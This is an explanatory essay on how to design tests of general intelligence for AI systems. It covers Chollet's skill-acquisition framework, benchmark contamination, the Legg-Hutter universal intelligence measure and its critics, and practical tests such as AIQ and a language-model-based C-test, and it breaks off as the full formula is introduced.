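# How to Design Tests of General Intelligence for AI Systems

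## What a test of general intelligence has to show

A test of general intelligence for an AI system measures how well the system handles tasks that neither it nor its developer has prepared for. Most AI testing has a narrower aim. For example, a company that builds transcription software checks how accurately it transcribes speech. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues consider that kind of check appropriate for software with a single job. But a general-purpose system will meet tasks that nobody could list at the time of the test. Its testers need a result that helps them predict how it will perform on those tasks, and a high score on a familiar task rarely does.

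### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. The machine evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project. Much of its strength also came from people. After Kasparov won a first match in 1996, the engineers improved the machine's endgame databases and its formula for valuing positions, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* describes a new chip that recognised chess concepts such as lines of attack.

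All this work produced skill only at chess. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Deep Blue could not play checkers, a simpler game. IBM says the machine's architecture was later used in finance and drug research, but engineers had to apply the design to those fields, and Deep Blue itself learned nothing about either.

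The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell observed in 1973 that human chess players plan, evaluate, redefine the situation and learn in several ways, and many people assumed that a program would need the same abilities to win. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this gets the inference backwards. Someone with those general abilities can learn chess, but a program can reach the same level through fast search and rules that apply only to chess. Chess skill is reasonable evidence of general ability in a person, who must have learned the game using abilities that also serve for other things, but a machine may not have acquired its skill that way.

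Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill, meaning how well it performs a given task, without improving its ability to acquire skills. They can do this by adding priors or experience. Priors are the knowledge or built-in features a system has before it starts the task, such as Deep Blue's endgame databases. Experience is the information a system receives about a task while learning it. As an example, he describes a lookup table that stores game situations with a suitable action for each, and returns the action for the nearest stored situation when given a new one. With unlimited recorded play, such a table could master any video game without getting better at anything its records do not resemble.

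OpenAI's program Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below championship level found reliable ways to win within days. The program also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker to the hardware store, but Beth can also find an address she has never visited. A test of only Alice's usual routes would rank Alice higher. The same work recommends judging generality by how much something learns, and treats it as a matter of degree. For example, a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games,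 but it still could not fetch milk from a shop.

Chollet draws the stricter conclusion that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. He based a formal measure of learning efficiency on this idea, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed measuring success across all computable environments.

### The parts of a test

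A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a well-known example, MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Training data is the material a system learns from before the test. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and much of its training data is text from the web.

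Contamination means that test tasks, or close copies of them, are present in a system's training data. If a teacher posts an MMLU question with a worked answer on a blog, and a developer later collects that blog for training, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. A paraphrase or translation can have the same effect as an exact copy. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on tasks from the same source as the test, such as one half of a question bank when the other half is the exam. No test answer has leaked in that case, but the score can still overstate how well the model would do elsewhere.

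Benchmark scores can overstate a system's ability even when developers act in good faith. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that when many developers try to improve on the same popular benchmark, they end up keeping the methods that happen to suit it. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on the test questions.

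The usual defence is the held-out task, which the designer keeps from the system and its developer until the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of short puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 25 public games that show people the format and 110 others that the foundation holds back for scoring.

A language model only takes in and puts out data, so it cannot play such a game unaided. It needs a harness, which is the software around the model that passes it the state of the game, enters its moves, stores its memory and gives it tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the coding assistant Claude Code as an example, and warns that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and the model together. The harness can change the score greatly. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness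 and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0.0% both ways.

Finally, a score needs a point of comparison, such as a human baseline. This is the performance of a defined sample of people on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public try each game without having seen it before. The sample has to be defined because chess grandmasters and beginners, for example, would give very different baselines for a chess program.

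### Degrees of generalisation

Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training or practice. The size of the difference matters, and Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation. A household robot that makes coffee can illustrate all four.

A system at the lowest degree does not generalise. The robot works in one kitchen where only one cup ever moves, and its developer has listed every place the cup can stand and programmed an arm movement for each. Even if the robot never fails, it does not face any uncertainty. Chollet's example is a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game.

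Local generalisation, or robustness, is the next step up. The developer trains the robot on thousands of pictures of cups in that kitchen, and it then grasps a cup that was not in the pictures. The new cup belongs to a range of cases that the training covered densely. Chollet thought in 2019 that machine learning had been concerned with this degree of generalisation since the 1950s. He also put some tests that look more demanding in this category, such as CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates new levels for the system to play. All the levels come from one known generator, and a developer with access to it can produce as much practice material as the system needs.

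To show broad generalisation, or flexibility, a robot has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chollet credits this test to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. The robot must find the cupboard, work out how to use an unfamiliar machine and perhaps cope with a missing filter. Its designers will not have foreseen some of these problems, although all of them are part of housework. In February 2026 robots could do only part of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but still did badly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events.

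A robot capable of extreme generalisation might also learn jobs outside the house, such as repairing a boat or keeping a café's accounts, which share only abstract features with making coffee. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples of extreme generalisation except humans and possibly some other animals. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience. He does not require competence at every conceivable task, because people lack it too. They navigate well in two dimensions, for example, but less well in three and hardly at all in four. A test based on this definition is limited to the range of human experience, and its designer should state that choice.

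### What is new to the developer

Suppose the robot does make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. An examiner would want to know whether its developer had been there before crediting the robot with broad generalisation. If the developer visited last week and wrote a routine for the awkward cupboard, the robot's success could depend on the developer's knowledge of that kitchen.

Chollet separates system-centric generalisation, which concerns situations the system itself has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, which concerns situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The second treats the developer as part of the system. His example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Its author, Thomas Evans, knew what the puzzles looked like and wrote the method for solving them into the program,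 so its success was mostly evidence of his own ability.

Adding more tasks does not remove the problem if developers know the whole list beforehand, because they can prepare for each task on it. The test needs novel tasks, ones that neither the system nor its developer has met or prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation set this standard for its official ranking in *ARC-AGI-3*, where it likened the systems it wanted to rank to a person who walks into a test centre knowing nothing about the games.

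The standard is harder to apply to a language model than to the robot, because the model's developer may not know whether a puzzle, or one very like it, was in the training data. Using a task that was created after training, or kept private until training ended, therefore gives stronger evidence than an assurance that nobody prepared for the test.

### How a language model learns during a test

If a test is meant to measure the ability to acquire skills, the system has to learn something during the test. A language model does most of its learning earlier, in training, which sets its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). It can still learn during a test in several ways.

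The simplest way for a model to learn a task is from its context, the text in front of it at a given moment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts research from 2020 showing that a large model can pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its context while its weights stay fixed. The original ARC puzzles, which Chollet released in 2019, work this way. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) treats the example pairs as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. The format doesn't require the solver to remember the rule afterwards.

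Because a model's context is limited, a harness may let the model save notes. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. It then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, which remain available when the context restarts. It does not train its weights on the test games. The harness used for the 62.7% result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also lets a model choose which notes to carry forward.

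The remaining route is to change the weights during the test. These changes last without taking up context, but they take a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on another. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the routes on 109 tasks from four settings, including a software library with faults to fix and a simulated laboratory. They gave a small model the tasks one after another and scored it on each before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight changes through reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised it to 51.6%.

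With old attempts to draw on, the model did better and saved effort by looking up less about its surroundings, but it also often skipped inspecting the task at hand and checking its own work. A single success rate would not show these changes in behavior. Bieger and colleagues had already complained that most proposals for testing intelligence take one measurement at one moment. They wanted tests to record how fast a system learns, how much it retains, what it transfers to other tasks and how much new learning interferes with old.

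### The designer's decisions

Testing the household robot requires eight decisions, and their order matters because the early ones limit the later ones.

The designer must first decide what to measure. Skill at making coffee, the ability to learn any household job and the ability to learn any job require different tests. The second decision is which tasks to use. Tasks in strangers' kitchens are enough to support a claim about housework, but a claim about generality requires very different kinds of work. Third, the designer must decide how to keep the tasks hidden from both the robot and its programmers.

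A robot that fails in a new kitchen may never have learned how the coffee machine works, or it may have learned but been unable to apply the knowledge. A designer can tell these failures apart by testing learning before generalisation. In the learning stage, the system must learn a new task. The generalisation stage then checks whether that learning carries over to changed or unseen tasks. This second stage needs variations of the original task, such as one with the machine's two buttons swapped, to show whether the system learned the rule or only the original cases.

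The sixth decision is about the test conditions: how many attempts and how much time the robot gets, which notes and tools it may keep from one kitchen to the next, and whether a person may step in. Next, the designer decides how to score the test, including whether a broken cup or a wasted half-hour counts against a success, and whether the people in the human baseline are baristas or ordinary householders. The last decision is what to conclude, which depends on all the others. Success in twenty unseen kitchens is good evidence that the robot can work in other kitchens, but very little evidence that it can work on a boat.

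## Measuring success across all computable environments

A test built from a selection of environments leaves others out. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided having to choose by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. Nobody can run the resulting definition as a test, but several researchers have built tests that approximate it.

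### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, which comes from reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

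Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which succeeds in half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can switch to a better guess. The player needs no instructions because it can learn the goal from the rewards, so the same definition can cover animals and machines that do not understand language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent may score low only because it never worked out what the task was.

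A definition of intelligence must also specify how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another earns 0.2 per step during 80 steps of exploration and 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by 900 to 936. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards.

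### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward, and μ is one of them. V is agent π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

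The set excludes environments that no computer could simulate, since nobody could test an agent in them and most would have no structure to learn. Chance events are allowed as long as a computer can calculate their probabilities. Legg and Hutter consider this a mild restriction, because a computer could in principle simulate every process in known physics in this sense.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for choosing the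 simpler rule. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents for the same habit, at least on average.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a long random string has high complexity because, in general, no program much shorter than the string will print it. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts half as much as one with 9.

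An agent that maximised this score would have to consider every computable environment it might be in. It would weight each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter had already described such an agent, called AIXI, and he and Legg derived their measure from that theory. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, but its score is the top of the scale.

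Legg and Hutter compared some very simple agents at the low end of their scale. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because many environments have some regular link between observations and rewarded actions. It still fails in an environment that only rewards doing the opposite of the previous action. An agent that remembers two steps can succeed there.

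Planning ahead also helps. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over the first two steps, resting earns about 0.05 in total, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves.

Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learning agents. The chess environment is complex, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments.

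### A worked example

However, the formula does not always give the generalist a higher score. Suppose there were only three environments, with agent A excellent in the first and poor in the others, and agent B reasonably good in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
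| Third | 6 bits | 0.015625 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A's score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.015625, or about 0.233. The same calculation gives B about 0.188. A scores higher because it specialises in the simplest environment, which has the most weight, even though A's unweighted average is under 0.4 and B's is 0.7. A weighted sum does not measure how evenly an agent succeeds across environments. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) proposed a separate score for generality.

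Now suppose the first environment has a complexity of 4 bits and the second 2 bits. The agents and their rewards are the same as before, but B now scores about 0.244 and A about 0.083.

A different reference machine can cause this kind of swap. The reference machine is the idealised computer that fixes the programming language, and a program's length depends on that language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare two kinds of machine. One resembles the programming language Lisp, which is convenient for handling lists, so environments made of lists have short programs and large weights. The other resembles Prolog, which is built around logical rules, so it gives more weight to environments with a logical structure. If A's speciality is a list game and the second environment is a logic puzzle, the choice between these machines could decide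 which agent ranks as more intelligent.

### How far the reference machine can move a score

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, and they defended their measure with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But the Legg-Hutter score depends mostly on environments with very short programs, and for those an extra 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In the worked example, a shift of two bits was enough to change the ranking.

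Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. Hutter also devised AIXI. They used a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards and a somewhat larger set of environments. In one environment they constructed, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They showed that some choice of weights gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

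A critic can rig the measure against any agent in this way. If AIXI's first action leads to hell, AIXI scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

Leike and Hutter also showed that, conversely, AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure stays fixed and AIXI is built around a badly chosen machine. Their bad machine gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy, and punishes it forever after the first deviation. As long as the policy brings in some reward, AIXI never deviates, so it never learns that the punishment wouldn't come. By the same method, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the maximum score.

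These proofs rely on machines built specifically to produce these results, and Leike and Hutter call those machines unnatural. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for machines that other machines can simulate easily, but his method required a stable ranking of all machines, and none exists. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone must still choose the standard. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that a Legg-Hutter score only has meaning for a stated machine.

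Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add the condition that agents may train on sample environments before the test. This matters a great deal, because an agent that had seen the heaven-and-hell environment in training would know which action to take first, while one that hadn't would have to guess. Even so, a claim about extremely capable agents is little help to a tester comparing ordinary ones, who should check whether the ranking stays the same on a different machine.

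### Three further objections

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on each environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Finding that program requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the same result, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also serve as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Their reply is a fair defence of the definition, but a tester still has to find a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity and show that it measures the same thing.

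The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that answers at once and an agent that needs a planet-sized computer get the same score if they earn the same rewards. Legg and Hutter defend this too, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate goal for engineers. They also accept an agent that relies on a gigantic table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments. Chollet disagrees, arguing that such a measure captures skill and not the ability to acquire it. The formula does give some credit for fast learning, because slow learners miss early rewards, but it doesn't account for what the agent knew at the start.

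*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) tries to bring resource use back into the measure by relating intelligence to the energy a system uses. To get a computable number, it replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. This makes the calculation easy, but the designer has to choose both the tasks and the weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

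The most damaging objection for a test designer is that the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. According to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the more interesting ones. A highly intelligent agent that was careless with trivial problems would therefore score poorly.

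Giving more weight to complex environments would not fix this alone, because a complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the difficult part of an environment can be reached only through one exact sequence of actions, so almost every agent will see only the simple part. Legg and Hutter knew that complexity and difficulty differ, and they chose complexity deliberately because Occam's razor concerns how complex a hypothesis is, not how hard it is to earn rewards.

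*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Yet weighting all environments equally would not work, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method does better than any other on average when every possible problem counts equally. Some have cited this theorem against Legg and Hutter, who answer that it does not apply to their measure because their weights are unequal. The measure can therefore rank agents only by assuming that some environments matter more than others, and the reference machine determines which ones.

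### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to design an "anytime intelligence test" that would suit any examinee, whether human, animal or machine, slow or fast, of low or high intelligence. The examiner should also be able to stop the test at any time and have a usable score, which would become more precise the longer the test ran.

Drawing environments at random according to the Legg-Hutter weights would produce the simplest ones again and again. The anytime test instead adjusts the environments to the examinee's level, so that a capable examinee does not spend the whole session on trivial ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate. A common choice is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 30 bits,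 so a 25-bit program that finishes in 8 steps, with a Kt of 28, counts as simpler. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, suggested a related remedy, the Speed Prior, which also takes running time into account.

The anytime test also restricts the environments. They must react promptly and distinguish good agents from bad ones, which rules out an environment that rewards everything. They must also be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. A related condition excludes environments in which an agent can get stuck in permanent reward or punishment. This removes the heaven-and-hell environment that Leike and Hutter later relied on, but it also means that the test no longer covers all computable environments.

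Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) needs no complexity values. They generate programs by choosing symbols at random and run each program as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often in the proportion that the formula requires. The agent's score is its unweighted average reward over all the programs drawn. This saves a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols.

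Their reference machine was an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, never read an input, or never wrote an output. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. The first bit of each program determined whether it flipped the signs of its rewards, and they ran each program both ways so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

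They tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the slowest. The random agent scored zero, as intended. When the agents had 100,000 steps in each environment, the others ranked as the researchers had expected:

- Freq came next, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores everything it observes.
- Three versions of Q-learning followed. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates as rewards arrive. The simplest version scored lowest of the three, and one that adjusts its own learning rate scored highest.
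- MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, came first.

MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents when they all had less time, because it was slow to learn its more complex model of the environment. AIQ rankings therefore depend on the length of the test.

Legg and Veness also varied the machine slightly, for example by changing the number of symbols on its tape or the order of its outputs, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. They called this a single data point. All the variants were still BF, so they did not test a machine built around lists or logical rules. The experiment does suggest that the preference for simplicity need not be as extreme as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's figure implies. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share came from programs of 20 or more, and many of those with about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible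 to the researchers.

### People against Q-learning

A test that ranks programs sensibly might still fail when people take it. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people and a standard Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

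Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The examinee could see everything but did not know which character was which, and had to work out where to go. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, with 350 steps across all seven. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them a hint that the program did not get.

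On a scale from −1 to 1, the program averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse as the pattern became more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.444 for the program and −0.257 for the people.

The experiment favoured the program because its developers had tuned it on environments of this kind, trying 400 combinations of settings with 1,000 sessions for each. They had therefore prepared for the test in the sense described in the previous section. With only 20 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction. But if the test measured general intelligence, the result should not have been close between university researchers and a simple learning program.

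Insa-Cabrera and colleagues themselves concluded that the test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They attributed much of the problem to the weighting, which favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted future tests to include more environments in which examinees build on earlier knowledge and interact socially with others. Legg and Veness suspected a narrower cause, that the environments' simple random structure suits algorithms better than people.

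The test could also be right, and people could simply be less general than they think. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether people would really score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The experiment cannot show which reading is correct, because that depends on what "general" should mean. If it means success across all computable environments, we cannot assume in advance that people will score well. Chollet proposes measuring success across the range of human experience instead, and by that standard a test on which people do no better than Q-learning has probably sampled the wrong tasks.

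The experiment does not refute the Legg-Hutter definition itself. Its seven small environments did not come from a general programming language, and the researchers estimated complexity by compressing the patterns of Good and Evil with an ordinary file-compression method.

### A language model as the reference machine

The most recent revision goes back to the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, before the Legg-Hutter measure. The test asks the examinee to continue a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A computer generates the series and grades their difficulty by Levin's Kt. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, the C-test was the only formal definition of intelligence to have produced a usable test.

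*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the C-test's minimal computer with a language model. A "program" is an instruction in ordinary language that makes the model produce the rest of a series. For a series that begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, the program might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The less probability the model assigns to those words, given the start of the series, the more bits the program takes. Adding the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes to reach the answer to this number of bits gives a version of Kt. Each extra bit on this scale doubles the estimated effort of searching for the solution, so 10 more bits means about 1,000 times as much search.

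A series qualifies for the C-test only if no other rule of similar complexity continues it differently. The series a, b, b, c, c doesn't qualify, because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after the first appears twice. Legg and Hutter noted that this requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

Hernández-Orallo used a fairly small model, with 14 billion weights, to check the items and tested twelve language models on them. Performance fell as estimated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the models' ability scores agreed fairly well with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI (a correlation of 0.76). The small model could certify items up to about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model tested, GPT5Sol. Because the designer generates each series from a known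 rule, the model that checks the items can be weaker than the models being tested, and the test can include items that no current system can solve.

This approach uses a reference machine that reflects human culture. A list of English kings counts as simple because the language model has already learned it, whereas for a bare computer it would be a long string of arbitrary letters. SuperARC, another recent test based on algorithmic complexity, makes the opposite choice. According to Hernández-Orallo, it mostly uses strings of zeros and ones to keep cultural knowledge out. Both choices are defensible, but a model with broad knowledge will look better on the first kind of test.

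The new C-test also avoids favoring trivial problems, since it reports performance at each level of difficulty and does not give most of the weight to the easiest items. However, Legg and Hutter objected that the original C-test is passive, because the examinee continues a series but never acts on anything, and the new version shares this limitation. Its score does not reflect the ability to explore an unfamiliar environment and plan a course of action through it, which their own definition was meant to include.

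## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills

An agent that works out how to succeed can earn the same Legg-Hutter score as one that had the answers stored from the start. Chollet wanted a measure that separates the two, so he compares the skill a system reaches with the information it needed to get there. He accounts for this information because a developer with unlimited priors or training data can give a system any level of skill.

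### How far money and data can buy skill

Chollet's evidence for this claim is his lookup table for video games. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block had imagined a more ambitious table that would pass for a person in conversation by storing a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some maximum length. Choi (2026) calculates in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would have to cover 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also notes that such a table is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

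So the claim is false if it means that a real developer could buy skill at any task. Chollet himself notes that 30 million recorded driving situations were not enough to teach a neural network to drive by plain imitation.

But a developer who knows a good rule does not need a table. A table of every product of two whole numbers would be infinitely long, whereas the procedure for long multiplication fits on a page and works for all of them. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of different correct outputs grows without limit. A multiplication program meets this definition without having learned anything. Its ability to generalise to numbers nobody has typed in before comes entirely from priors, because its programmer already understood multiplication.

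A system can therefore become skilled without generalising if the domain is small enough for training data to cover densely, or if the developer already has a compact rule to build in. Neither is true of open-ended conversation, so a program that converses well must be generalising somehow. But its score doesn't show how much text it needed to reach that level, which a measure of learning ability has to take into account.

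### The terms of the definition

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The scope is the set of tasks the tester cares about, each with a value attached. For a test of human-like intelligence, these are tasks that matter to people. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route. A human-like scope might include the first task and leave out the second.

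Chollet also separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. If a developer trains a neural network to play a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. In the training phase, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the system updates itself using feedback on the response. This sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. In the evaluation phase, the final skill program faces new situations without further help from the system that made it. Its average score is its skill, and the tester sets the minimum score that counts as solving the task.

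The other three terms are ratios of algorithmic information. H(a) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a, and H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a from input b. Sol is the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and IS₀ is the intelligent system before training.

**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing after training on past cases:

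$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol}, \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If it also solves the evaluation, the difficulty is zero. Chollet illustrates a case where it doesn't with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

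Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, so the simplest account of the past may not be enough. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's preference for simple hypotheses. However, he chose the third label to make the point, and if −0.1 had been labelled "false", the shorter rule would have been correct.

**Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

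$$P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess program with an encyclopaedia in its memory has hardly any more priors about chess than one without.

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(\text{Sol})} \sum_t \left[ H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_t) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_t, \text{data}_t) \right]$$

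At each step t, the bracket measures how much closer the new data could bring the system to the solution if it used them perfectly. Suppose a fast learner learns everything in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100. If both go through all 100 steps, only the first 10 add to the fast learner's experience, while all 100 add to the slow learner's.

The full formula combines the terms:

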